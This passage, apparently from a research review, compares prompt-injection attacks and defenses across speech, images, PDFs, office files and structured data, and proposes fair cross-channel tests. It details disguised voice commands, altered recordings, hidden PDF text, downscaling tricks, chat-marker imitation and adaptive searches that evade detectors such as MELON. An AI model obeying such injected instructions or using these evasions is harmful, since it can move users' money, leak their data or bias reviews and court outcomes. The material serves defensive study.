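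A third prompt told the model to obey only registered voices. The warnings still stopped the robot 57.8% of the time, since a model can't recognize a voice from a transcript. In a separate comparison, the software labeled the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown. This cut the attack's success rate on InternVL3.5 from 11.8% to 4.9%, but the rate barely changed on GPT-5-Nano and rose slightly on the other two models. Without training, most of the models didn't treat the label as a reason to distrust the warning.

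These false warnings also show a limit of the data-instruction boundary. An agent that summarizes a document can safely ignore every instruction in it, but a robot should stop when a stranger shouts that someone is in danger. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends recording each transcript's origin and requiring confirmation through another channel, such as typing, before important actions. That would suit a payment better than an emergency stop, because in an emergency there is no time to type.

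Some newer filters check the sound as well as the words. *AudioGuard* (2026) runs a text filter on the transcript and a detector on the recording, then combines their results, so it can use evidence that the transcript leaves out, such as background sounds or characteristics of the speaker.

### Commands played over the user's voice

In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker plays a command while the user is speaking. They prepared 200 pairs of commands in eight settings, including smart homes, banking and navigation. In one pair, the user asks the agent to turn up the air conditioning while the attacker tells it to switch off the burglar alarm.

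The researchers generated the user's and the attacker's commands as speech in different voices, then disguised the attacker's command and laid it over the user's. Some of the ten disguises moved the command to frequencies that people can't hear, some distorted it until it resembled noise, and others sped it up or used a dialect or a foreign language. The researchers also made the attacker's audio louder so that it could compete with the user's voice.

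They tested eleven models in a simulated environment with more than 50 tools, and another model judged whose command each one had followed. The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | User's command completed, no attack | User's command completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 41.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 36.8% | 59.7% |
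| GPT-4o Audio | 83.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5% | 16.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 10.1% | 27.0% |

The model that resisted attacks best, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also the worst at carrying out the user's commands, so it may have understood less. But understanding speech well doesn't always make a model easier to attack. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed the most user commands when there was no attack, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly less often than average.

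Success rates depended heavily on how the command was disguised. Commands carried on ultrasound succeeded 81.6% of the time and those in a foreign language 72.4%, but whispered commands succeeded only 5.8% of the time. Success rates also varied with which of six short phrases began the command. Announcing that the previous task was complete worked best, at 60.8%, while imitating the end of the model's own reasoning worked worst, at 19.7%. Because every command began with one of these phrases, the test doesn't show how often commands would succeed without one.

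The study has no text comparison, so it can't show whether speech gives an attacker more or less influence than writing. Its attacks also differ from an injection in a document, because the attacker's speech sometimes drowned out the user's. Where the two overlapped most, models often completed fewer than 20% of the user's commands. A model may then have obeyed the attacker because that was the only command it could make out. Even when both speakers were clear, nothing in the recording was labeled as data.

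Mingxiao Liu and colleagues tried two prompt defenses on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which helped somewhat, and a system of their own called CADV. CADV separates the recording into two tracks and turns each voice into a vector, $e_1$ and $e_2$. It then measures how similar the voices are as

$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert}$$

CADV transcribes the second track if $s$ is below a threshold that depends on how loud that track is. It blocks the request if the transcript appears to contain meaningful speech.

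CADV reduced the success rate of high-frequency commands from 70.6% to 2.3%, but foreign-language commands still succeeded 29.0% of the time and ultrasonic ones 34.0%. CADV also blocked legitimate requests when other people were talking, 14% of the time with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from a small meeting room. In four places with less conversation, the rate was at most 1.5%. The researchers did not test attacks that clone or replay the user's voice, which would undermine the comparison of speakers.

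In a test with 20 volunteers on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In a separate physical test, average success across the disguises fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle.

### Training a model to ignore bystanders

A voice agent can fail in the same way even when the command isn't disguised. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested whether models would ignore a command from a bystander. In each case, one voice started the conversation and another, farther away, gave a command, such as to place an order. Six models each stayed silent at most 14% of the time, even though the prompt allowed silence. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but ignored only 1% of the bystander's.

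The researchers then trained Qwen3-Omni on recordings of both kinds. It ignored 73 of 80 bystander commands in the test set, up from none before training, and still chose the right tool for every command from the nearby user. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on sound can teach a model which speech to obey.

But the model had partly learned to ignore distant speech. When the bystander sounded as close as the user, the model ignored only 35% to 50% of the bystander's commands, depending on whether a pause came first. More balanced training raised this to between 66% and 83%, but the model then did worse at choosing tools on a separate test. No attacker tried to beat either version. An attacker with a loudspeaker could probably imitate a nearby voice, so the 73 out of 80 is weak evidence of security.

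Recognizing the speaker isn't always enough. *MSI-Bench* (2026) includes conversations in which one participant asks for an action that only another participant may approve. The agent has to recognize who is speaking and remember who has authority over what.

### Altered recordings

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack which alters a recording that a user later asks a model to transcribe or describe. The attacker uses the model's weights to compute changes that make the model produce chosen output, such as a tool call. The attacker controls the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask, so the attack optimizes the changes over 100 different user requests. It also pushes the model's attention toward the recording and away from the request. The changes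 take the form of a slight echo instead of added noise.

On requests it had not been optimized for, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average across 13 open models, depending on the goal. Versions optimized for a single request worked much less often on other requests. Three of the models could use tools, and the attack made them search the web, download files and email the user's calendar to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini carried out the calendar attack only 59% of the time, largely because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

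The researchers based their claim that people wouldn't notice on acoustic measurements and didn't test it with human listeners. They also compared the altered recordings with versions that already had a natural echo, not with the echo-free originals. The altered sound may well pass as a recording from an ordinary room, but someone who knew the original could notice a difference.

Meng Chen and colleagues also tried their attack on three commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral, using recordings that had already worked on open models. The recordings triggered unauthorized tool calls 58% and 65% of the time on hosted versions of the open models, and 41% of the time on a larger Mistral model with the same sound encoder. In the Repeat-After-Me tests, computed pixel changes triggered tool calls on commercial models at most 10% of the time. But the commercial voice models were closely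 related to the ones used to make the attack, so the results don't show that sound is the easier channel.

Defenses adapted from text gave little protection. Adding examples of injections to the prompt lowered the attack success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught only 28% of attacks. This check caught openly malicious answers more often than refusals to do the user's task, which looked like normal responses.

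The best detector compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the attacker weakened the recording's pull on the model's attention, a change that lowered the attack success rate by no more than ten points. Detectors that looked for changes in the model's predictions after resampling or filtering the recording did little better than chance. With images, JPEG compression greatly weakened one pixel-based attack, but the audio experiment tested whether resampling and filtering help detect attacks, not whether they stop them.

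### Comparing sound with images

The image and speech results agree most closely on fixed attacks, which worked less well on the models tested when a program turned the text into pictures or speech. The speech evidence comes from two models and one set of templates. Image attacks with readable words became much more successful when an attacker could reword them hundreds of times, but no study here ran the same kind of search on spoken wording. Yupeng Chen and colleagues found that written jailbreaks converted to speech often worked at least as well as jailbreaks designed for audio, so effective wording can still work when spoken, although the attacker in those tests was the user.

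Prompt defenses were unreliable for both images and sound, and they can also make models refuse many more harmless requests. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a defensive prompt reduced the average success rate of spoken jailbreaks from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17% to 46%.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether training a model to resist text injections also protects it against spoken ones. SecPO's text training stopped the image attacks tried against it, but nobody has reported a comparable test with speech. The theoretical bound on differences between text and speech suggests that such training could carry over when a model represents the two similarly. ARGUS stopped fixed spoken injections, but only after it had been fitted to sound. A direct test would be to train a model on text injections alone and then give attackers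 the same number of attempts in text and in speech.

Even a good result in that test would apply mainly to recordings that the software can label as untrusted. With a live microphone, the software first has to work out which parts of the recording came from the user. The nearest equivalent for images is a screenshot that contains both the user's notes and a stranger's email, but the software can sometimes separate those by using the page's code, which a microphone recording doesn't have.

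## PDFs and structured files: which version of a document the model receives

An agent that receives a voice message works from the sound or a transcript. A file is more complicated because it can contain several versions of its content, which may not match.

A PDF stores commands that draw letters and pictures at set positions on a page. A viewer runs those commands and shows the user the finished page. Many AI applications instead use an extractor, a program that collects the stored characters (the text layer) without drawing anything. The file can also contain form fields, annotations such as comments, and metadata such as a title and description, some of which never appear on the page.

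The user, an injection filter and the model can therefore each work from a different version of the same file.

### One invoice, four copies of an instruction

Suppose an attacker sends a one-page PDF invoice containing four copies of an instruction to pay a different account. The first is in pale gray text on the white page, the second is part of a picture and exists only as pixels, the third is in the metadata, and the fourth is the value of a form field. The table shows which copies reach the model.

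| Location of the instruction | Text extraction | Page rendered as an image | OCR of the rendered page | Extraction and rendering together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale text | Yes | If the model can make out the letters | Often not | Yes |
| Picture | No | If the words are legible | If OCR can read the words | If the words are legible |
| Metadata | Only if the software adds it | No | No | Only if the software adds it |
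| Form field | Depends on the extractor | Only if the page displays the field | Only if the page displays the field | If either method picks it up |

None of these methods keeps out all four copies. Extraction ignores the picture but turns the pale text into ordinary text because it discards color. Rendering leaves out the metadata and any hidden field but lets in the picture. Using both can help a model with complicated layouts, but it lets in everything that either method lets in alone.

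As with images, an instruction can get past a filter that checks a different version of the document from the one the model receives. A filter that scans OCR output could miss the pale text while the model receives it through text extraction. Other parts of a file can carry instructions too. Vivian points out that photo-sorting software may give the model file names, descriptions and EXIF data (details stored with a photograph), so an attacker who controls one of those doesn't need to alter the picture.

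### How the page and its text come apart

In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) looked systematically for ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from what the page shows, and confirmed 25. Eleven hide text, for instance by making it transparent, placing it off the page or covering it with a solid shape. Three change the order in which an extractor reads visible words, and eight exploit missing or unusual font information.

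Some PDF attacks need no hidden text. The PDF format lets a file declare which characters a drawn shape stands for, so that software can search the page or read it aloud. An attacker can make the page show "SAFE" while the declared text is "FRAUD". A filter that looks for invisible text finds nothing, because everything on the page is visible.

Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services through their official interfaces. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Most of these succeeded at least eight times. When they removed the manipulation but kept the rest of the document, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's content.

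How the service processed the file mattered more than which model it ran. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 methods. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's service but 17 through Microsoft's Azure. In Google's Gemini web chat, none of the methods worked in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, so a developer who tested only a short file would have missed the problem. The researchers suggest that the service reads short documents as images and switches to text extraction for long ones, perhaps to save money.

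The text extracted from an Office document can also differ from what a reader sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its number format divides the value by a thousand. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. Across Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Li found 19 places where at least one extractor read content that the normal view hides, and 12 where at least one dropped content that the view shows. PowerPoint extractors mostly added hidden material, such as speaker notes, while Word extractors mostly lost visible material, such as footers and footnotes.

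Li then built five misleading documents and gave each one to eight products ten times in October 2026. The table shows how often the products accepted the attacker's version without noting a discrepancy.

| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, 80% | Claude Code, 24% |
| Google | Gemini, 100% | Antigravity, 22% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, 40% | Codex, 82% |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 80% | Copilot CLI, 86% |

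Claude Code and Antigravity did better because they often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, while Codex and Copilot CLI relied on standard extraction. The chat assistants and coding agents received different requests, so their columns aren't strictly comparable. But when Li gave three models the same misleading extracted text for four of the documents, all three gave the attacker's answer every time.

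Both studies used false content instead of commands, so for prompt injection they show what reaches the model, not whether it obeys.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Software may also shrink an uploaded picture before the model receives it. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published an attack that exploits this step. The image looks harmless at full size but shows an instruction at the smaller size.

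In the simplest case, the software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can draw letters using only those pixels. At full size, they fill a sixteenth of the letters' area and can look like faint grain, but in the smaller copy they form solid letters.

Other methods combine the pixels in each block. If pixel $i$ has brightness $p_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the new pixel is $q = \sum_i w_i p_i$. To change $q$ by $\Delta q$ with the smallest total squared change to the original, the attacker sets

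$$\Delta p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\Delta q$$

With 16 equal weights, every pixel has to change by the full $\Delta q$, so the letters are as visible at full size as in the smaller copy. When a few pixels have most of the weight, the attacker can change mainly those and leave the rest almost untouched. Equal averaging therefore prevents the attacker from hiding text this way. A filter should also check the smaller copy, since the original may contain no readable words.

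### Papers, court filings and email

Nature reported in July 2025 that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints with such text. In ten, the text was only an instruction to write a positive review, and in three it included a detailed outline of the review.

Studies disagree about how well prompts hidden in papers influence AI reviews. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested prompts from real preprints on GPT-4o. The reviews were positive, but GPT-4o also rated the same papers highly without the hidden text, so the praise doesn't show that the prompts worked. It also ignored an instruction not to mention weaknesses.

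*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) instead found a high risk of manipulation from simple hidden prompts. According to *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025), that study compared several models' reviews of clean and altered versions of 1,000 papers from a machine-learning conference. It first converted each PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format, which removes any sign that the instruction was white text on a white background. The other study gave ChatGPT the PDF itself. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, although the models and prompts also differed.

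Hidden text has also appeared in court filings. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a US plaintiff who used white 3-point type to tell any AI system reading a filing to side with him. The judge revoked his right to file electronically. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that odd white gaps in the text revealed the hidden instructions, and Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he responded by hiding more.

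In a Brazilian case, the court's own AI flagged the hidden text, and the lawyers were fined $16,000 (Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*). A system that reads the text layer can therefore detect an instruction that a person looking at the page would miss. The two cases show that people attempt such attacks, but neither is evidence that the attacks work.

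Phishing emails can target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analyzed by the security company Barracuda. The visible message had a password-protected attachment, while hidden text could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda found that attackers often hide such instructions in HTML comments, text that styling makes invisible, encoded data or zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or how often assistants obeyed.

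### Comparing formats directly

An ideal experiment would put the same injection in plain text, a PDF, an office document, HTML, JSON, CSV and metadata, and give all seven to the same agents. No such study seems to exist, but three narrower ones compare some of these conditions.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on web pages containing injections, using four forms of each page and 5,200 runs in total. Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time when the model received plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a page snapshot and 0.2% with the server's raw response. A model can tell from HTML that an instruction is in a comment or hidden by the page's styling, but conversion to plain text removes that information. However, the longer forms exceeded some models' input limits, and those failures looked like resistance to the attack, so the real gap may be smaller.

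The gap between text and files can also depend on how the attacker disguises the instruction. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested an agent system with injections delivered as text or in files. Undisguised instructions succeeded about equally often in both, at 5.5% and 5.9%. Instructions hidden with Unicode characters never succeeded as text but succeeded in 116 of 455 runs (25.5%) as files. The 25.5% may be somewhat high because successes were counted by a fixed rule, which for another disguise gave a rate of about 13.6%, compared with about 9% from an LLM judge. The difference between text and files is still large, and a text-only test would have missed it.

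In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), models wrote compliance documents from technical specifications. Injections succeeded 57.0% of the time when placed inside the source document and 73.2% of the time when added to the end of the prompt. This comparison is weaker evidence about file formats, because moving an instruction into the prompt also changes its position and may make it look more like the user's request.

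### Why field boundaries don't bind a model

Structured data looks safer than a free-form document because every item has a labeled place. A JSON invoice might have one field called "amount" and another called "note". A JSON parser treats everything inside the quotation marks that follow the "note" label as that field's value. Any quotation mark within the value must have a backslash before it, so the text can't end the field early. A program that reads only "amount" never uses the note, whatever it contains.

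When software gives a language model a whole JSON record, the field names, quotation marks and braces become tokens in the same sequence as the user's request. The model has learned what those symbols usually mean, but nothing forces it to follow their rules. An instruction in the record's note field can therefore influence what the model does with the amount field. Checking the JSON's structure won't catch the instruction, because the JSON is still valid. Instructions in a CSV cell or a metadata field can have the same effect.

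Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested injections that imitated the markers separating messages in a chat, so that part of a tool's output looked like a new message from the system or user. Across six open models from 2025 or earlier, the imitated markers raised the average attack success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. Adding an invented conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to the attacker's request raised the InjecAgent average to 52.3%.

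The imitation usually worked best when it matched the target's own format. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of injections in its own format but at most 0.3% of those in any other model's format. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can combine several formats in one injection, which also worked better than ordinary injections on the three models tested.

One defense is to delete the markers from untrusted content, as StruQ does with its reserved tokens, but a filter that deletes only exact copies would miss altered markers. When Chang and colleagues changed a tenth of the characters in the markers, the attack still worked better than an ordinary injection on all three models they tried. Detectors reduced the success rate, but they removed the whole tool output whenever they flagged it, so the agent often lost information it needed. These tests did not include SecPO,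 which was developed later.

Format can also affect which claims a model uses in its answer. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models pairs of contradictory claims as prose, tables, Wikipedia-style infoboxes or knowledge graphs (facts listed as subject, relation and object). When the two claims were in different formats, the models acknowledged both in only 3% to 24% of answers.

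When the structured and prose versions held the same amount of information, models that chose a side chose prose more often. They preferred the table to prose 39.8% of the time, the knowledge graph 33.6% and the infobox 23.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Adding facts to the structured version made models favor it more, while damaging its brackets and separators made them favor it less, even though the facts stayed the same.

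An attacker who wants a model to believe a false invoice total might therefore do better with a sentence than a table cell. But the experiment used facts, so it doesn't show which format makes a model more likely to obey instructions. The ranking of the structured formats also varied, with knowledge graphs doing better than tables in the main comparison but worse when the researchers controlled the amount of information.

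### Giving everyone the same version

One remedy is to render every file into a single standard form, such as page images, and use only that form. The user, filter and model then start from the same content. This also removes metadata, hidden fields and misleading font information, at least if the application doesn't switch back to text extraction for long documents.

Rendering a document before the model reads it is slow and loses exact characters, spreadsheet formulas and link addresses. On the same hardware, Liu and Ming's scan of a PDF's internal structure took under 0.3 seconds per file, while rendering the file and running OCR took more than 20 seconds. Rendering programs can also produce different versions of the same page. In Li's tests on 26 PowerPoint layouts, two programs gave different reading orders for one layout.

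Li's own defense, Prism, uses the Office format's rules to work out what a person would see, then gives the model only that text. It renders the document only when the rules aren't enough, as with the order of text boxes on a slide. On 28 further attack documents, three models gave the attacker's answer in all 84 trials with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism. The rule-based part takes about half a millisecond, but rendering takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it. Prism can also miss text that is technically visible but too small to read. In one test, half-point type got past the rule-based part.

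### Looking for differences between versions

Another approach keeps the original file and looks for mismatches between the extracted text and the visible page. *PhantomLint* (2025) takes each block of extracted text, renders the smallest part of the page that should contain it, and runs OCR on the result. It reports words that are missing from the OCR output and look like a prompt. The second condition avoids many false alarms, but it could let through a hidden false statement that doesn't resemble an instruction.

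Without such a condition, harmless files would trigger many alarms. Li found speaker notes in 71% of a sample of real presentations and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. Liu and Ming's scanner raised high-confidence font warnings for 6.8% of academic PDFs. The researchers inspected 30 of those warnings and found all of them harmless.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested whether a detector benefits from information about a PDF's structure. They made 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions, along with harmless versions of the same documents. PromptGuard, a detector that received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the injected test files. A detector that used both text and structure missed 2 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

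The combined detector's advantage over PromptGuard may come from its training rather than its use of structure, because it had trained on files from the same generator, while PromptGuard was an existing general-purpose tool. Detectors that used structure alone did much worse. A text-only detector trained on the benchmark scored perfectly, but partly by recognizing artificial phrases that the generator left in the files. The combined detector also struggled with unfamiliar methods. When the attacker spelled out the instruction as an acrostic, it ranked the injected file above its harmless twin only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than chance.

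The false alarms also matter more in use than in a balanced test. If one in 1,000 incoming PDFs contained an injection, 10,000 PDFs would include 10 attacks. At the measured false-alarm rate of 4%, the detector would also flag about 400 harmless files.

### Removing what the task doesn't need

The simplest remedy is to delete unused parts of a file before the model receives it. An agent that pays invoices rarely needs a PDF's metadata, comments or hidden fields. With JSON, the software can pass on only the fields the task requires and check their types, so that "amount" can contain a number but not a sentence. Barracuda also recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters from emails.

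Some tasks need this material. Speaker notes may contain the explanation a user wants summarized, alternative text describes pictures to people who can't see them, and Persian spelling uses zero-width characters. Developers have to choose what to remove for each task, but those building a general-purpose assistant may not know in advance what users will ask.

The software also has to delete the hidden words themselves, not just the formatting that hides them. Converting a web page to plain text can remove only the formatting, which leaves the hidden instruction looking like any other sentence. The software has to delete short pieces of hidden text as well as whole paragraphs. Liu and Ming found that Kimi K2.6's file service usually removed hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible reference code, which changed the model's answer.

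Cleaning a file cannot remove an instruction that the attacker prints in ordinary type, because the user, the filter and the model all receive it. The human attackers in the Pictionary tests printed their instructions this way.

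## How to compare robustness across channels

An instruction printed on an invoice can reach a model as extracted text, as a page image or, if someone reads it aloud to a voice agent, as audio. A fair comparison would change only the form of the instruction and keep the attacker, task and model the same. No study seems to have done this for a defense trained on text. In the SecPO tests, for example, the image attackers had different goals from the text attackers.

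### A test that could separate the views

Researchers could take one agent and prepare three versions of its model: the original, one trained to resist injections in text, and one trained on the same number of injections spread across text, images, audio and files. They would test each version against the same attacker in every channel, then repeat the attacks with a safeguard outside the model, such as a rule that the agent may pay only listed suppliers.

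| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| A boundary learned from text carries over | Text training cuts successful attacks by about the same proportion in every channel |
| Other channels need their own training | Text training cuts attacks much less outside text, and mixed training closes the gap |
| Models obey images less than text | Attacks on the original model succeed less often through images, even after an equal search in each channel |
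| The boundary should be enforced outside the model | Some attacks beat every version of the model, but the outside control stops the harmful action in all channels |

Only the first two views predict opposite results. A model could be less likely to obey instructions in images than in text before any training, and its text training could also carry over to images, so the test could support several views at once.

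### The same task, role and order

The user's request and the attacker's intended action should be the same in every channel. In Cao and colleagues' VPI-Bench, one model attempted the attacker's task far more often when asked to reply to emails than when asked to summarize them. A study that paired text injections with replies and image injections with summaries would therefore make images look safer because of the task, even if the channel made no difference.

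The software around the model also has to stay the same. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in two agent frameworks against the same set of indirect attacks. The attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw.

The image and the text should arrive in the same message role, since the role alone may lead a model to obey instructions in an image. A fair test could have one file-reading tool return the same invoice as text in one run and as an image in the next.

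The order of the inputs is easy to overlook. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, gave six models an image or recording together with a written description that contradicted it, such as the wrong color for a cup. They instructed the models to answer from the attachment. That instruction always came first and the question last, so they could swap the attachment and the description without moving anything else.

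Models followed the attachment more often when it came second in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. Switching the order of the attachment and an unrelated description made much less difference, so the effect depended mainly on the conflict between the two sources. In the image tests, the effect persisted even when the prompt included an instruction to prioritize the image in a conflict.

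An earlier study, *Words or Vision*, had found the opposite, that models followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced that result on a small Qwen model and traced it to the prompt layout, which moved the task instructions along with the text. On the same 807 examples, putting the image last made the model choose the image's answer 28.6 points less often when the instructions moved with the text, but 9.5 points more often when they stayed in place.

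These experiments used models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters and tested conflicting facts, so the effect on injections in a large model could be smaller or larger. But an effect of this size could explain much of an apparent difference between channels. A test should therefore keep the instructions in place, run both orders and report each result separately.

### Whether the model can read the injection

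An attack can fail because the model resisted it or because the model never made out the words. To tell these apart, researchers can ask the same version of the model, in a separate conversation, to transcribe the image or recording. For a file, they can log what the parser passed on. They should repeat the check with the defense in place, since a defense that blurs images may work partly by making the text harder to read.

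*MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in its benchmark for phone-operating agents only if the injection is visible in the intended channel. This rules out some tests in which the model can't read the injection, but words visible on a screen may still be too small or faint for a particular model.

Injections the model can't read should still count as failed attacks in the overall rate, because that rate describes the risk of using the current model. The rate among readable injections is a better guide to what might happen with a successor that can read more injections.

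### A separate search in each channel

A comparison between channels can be badly misleading if it relies on fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The automated attacks repeatedly propose candidates, score the model's responses, select the best candidates and update the search. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

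On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the rates were 2% and 96%. A study that used the adaptive search for text and the fixed attacks for images would therefore make the defenses look much more robust on images, even if the channel made no difference.

A fair comparison would also give the attacker the same information about the defense in every channel, because that information can affect the success rate. One of the 12 defenses, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. When the attacker did know, the search found injections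 that told the model to behave normally if it was summarizing, and success rose to 95%.

A fair comparison across channels requires more than giving each search the same number of attempts. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared five adaptive text attacks that could each query the target equally often. Against a filter called DataFilter, the best attack succeeded 33.4% of the time and the next best 5.7%. A search designed for text could be weak at attacking images, so a low success rate for images might reflect a poor search. Researchers can reduce this risk by using more than one kind of search in each channel. An image attacker should also be able to change the size, position and color of the words, with each version counting as an attempt.

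Zhang and colleagues, who created Pictionary, came close to this design. They ran separate automated searches against text and images with equal budgets, then tried the text attacks as images. On DirectInject, their attacking language model developed short additions against text that succeeded on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 92.9% of the time as text but only 14.3% as images. Additions it developed directly against images succeeded 56.1% of the time, so testing images only with the text attacks would have greatly understated the danger.

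Attacks developed against images aren't always stronger than those developed against text. On Kimi-K2.6, attacks developed against text succeeded 3.1% of the time when delivered as images, compared with 2.0% for attacks developed against images. Researchers should therefore test every attack in every channel that can carry it. They should also report success rates after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, because a large initial gap between channels may disappear as the attacker keeps trying.

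Testing should include human attackers as well as automated search. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because more than 500 people took part in the competition, but it shows that a failed automated search doesn't prove a defense is secure.

### Attacks that use two channels at once

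A phone-operating agent often receives a screenshot together with a text description of the screen. *MobileInject* tested the same instruction in one or both of these. Putting it in both also repeats it, and repetition alone could make it more effective, so the paper included conditions in which the instruction appeared twice in the same channel. The table gives attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

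| Location of the instruction | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Screenshot | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| One copy in each | n/a | 85.4% |

Repetition explains little of the combined attack's advantage over text alone. But the advantage is only 12.5 points, and the results come from one older model and four kinds of task.

In 30 of 108 cases in a related comparison, the agent resisted the instruction when it appeared in either channel alone but followed it when it appeared in both. Some of these results could be due to chance, because an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task. Judging the figure also requires the number of cases in which the attack succeeded through a single channel but failed through both.

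A defense could do well in text and images separately but fail when an attacker combines them. The Repeat-After-Me tests on a personal assistant suggested this problem for undefended models. The matched test should therefore include an attacker who controls both channels but has no more attempts than the others, and compare this attacker with one who repeats the instruction in a single channel.

### What counts as success, and what the user gets

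Testers should report exact successes, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, separately from attempts with a wrong detail, because a model may follow an instruction in an image but copy a digit of the account number incorrectly. Software can confirm exact successes by checking the bank's records. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be fooled, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

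The test also has to measure whether the agent completes the user's task, both on clean inputs and under attack, as Lu and colleagues did for ARGUS. Otherwise, an agent that does nothing would appear perfectly secure. In *MobileInject*, attacks on the model GLM-4.6V succeeded only 14.8% of the time in one agent framework, but the agent never completed the user's task under attack. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases, so it probably accepted many attacks that it then failed to carry out.

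Security and utility are easier to interpret together than as separate averages. With GPT-4.1, the phone agent completed only the user's task in 12.0% of attacked runs, only the attacker's in 40.7%, and neither in 47.2%. In most of the roughly 59% of runs where the attack failed, the agent also failed to complete the user's task, which the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

These runs stopped as soon as the agent completed either task, so they could rarely show it completing both. That outcome may be the most dangerous for a user, because they receive the expected result and have no reason to look for anything else. A better test would let each run continue until the agent finishes.

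### An invented example

Suppose that researchers run this test with 100 cases in each channel and get the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Channel | Success without the defense | Success with the defense | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80% | 8% | 90% |
| Images | 40% | 20% | 50% |

If $a_0$ is the success rate without the defense and $a_1$ the rate with it, the relative reduction is

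$$r = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

which gives $1 - 8/80 = 0.9$ for text and $1 - 20/40 = 0.5$ for images. The defense carried over in part, since it stopped half of the image attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But images were half as dangerous as text before the defense and are two and a half times as dangerous after it.

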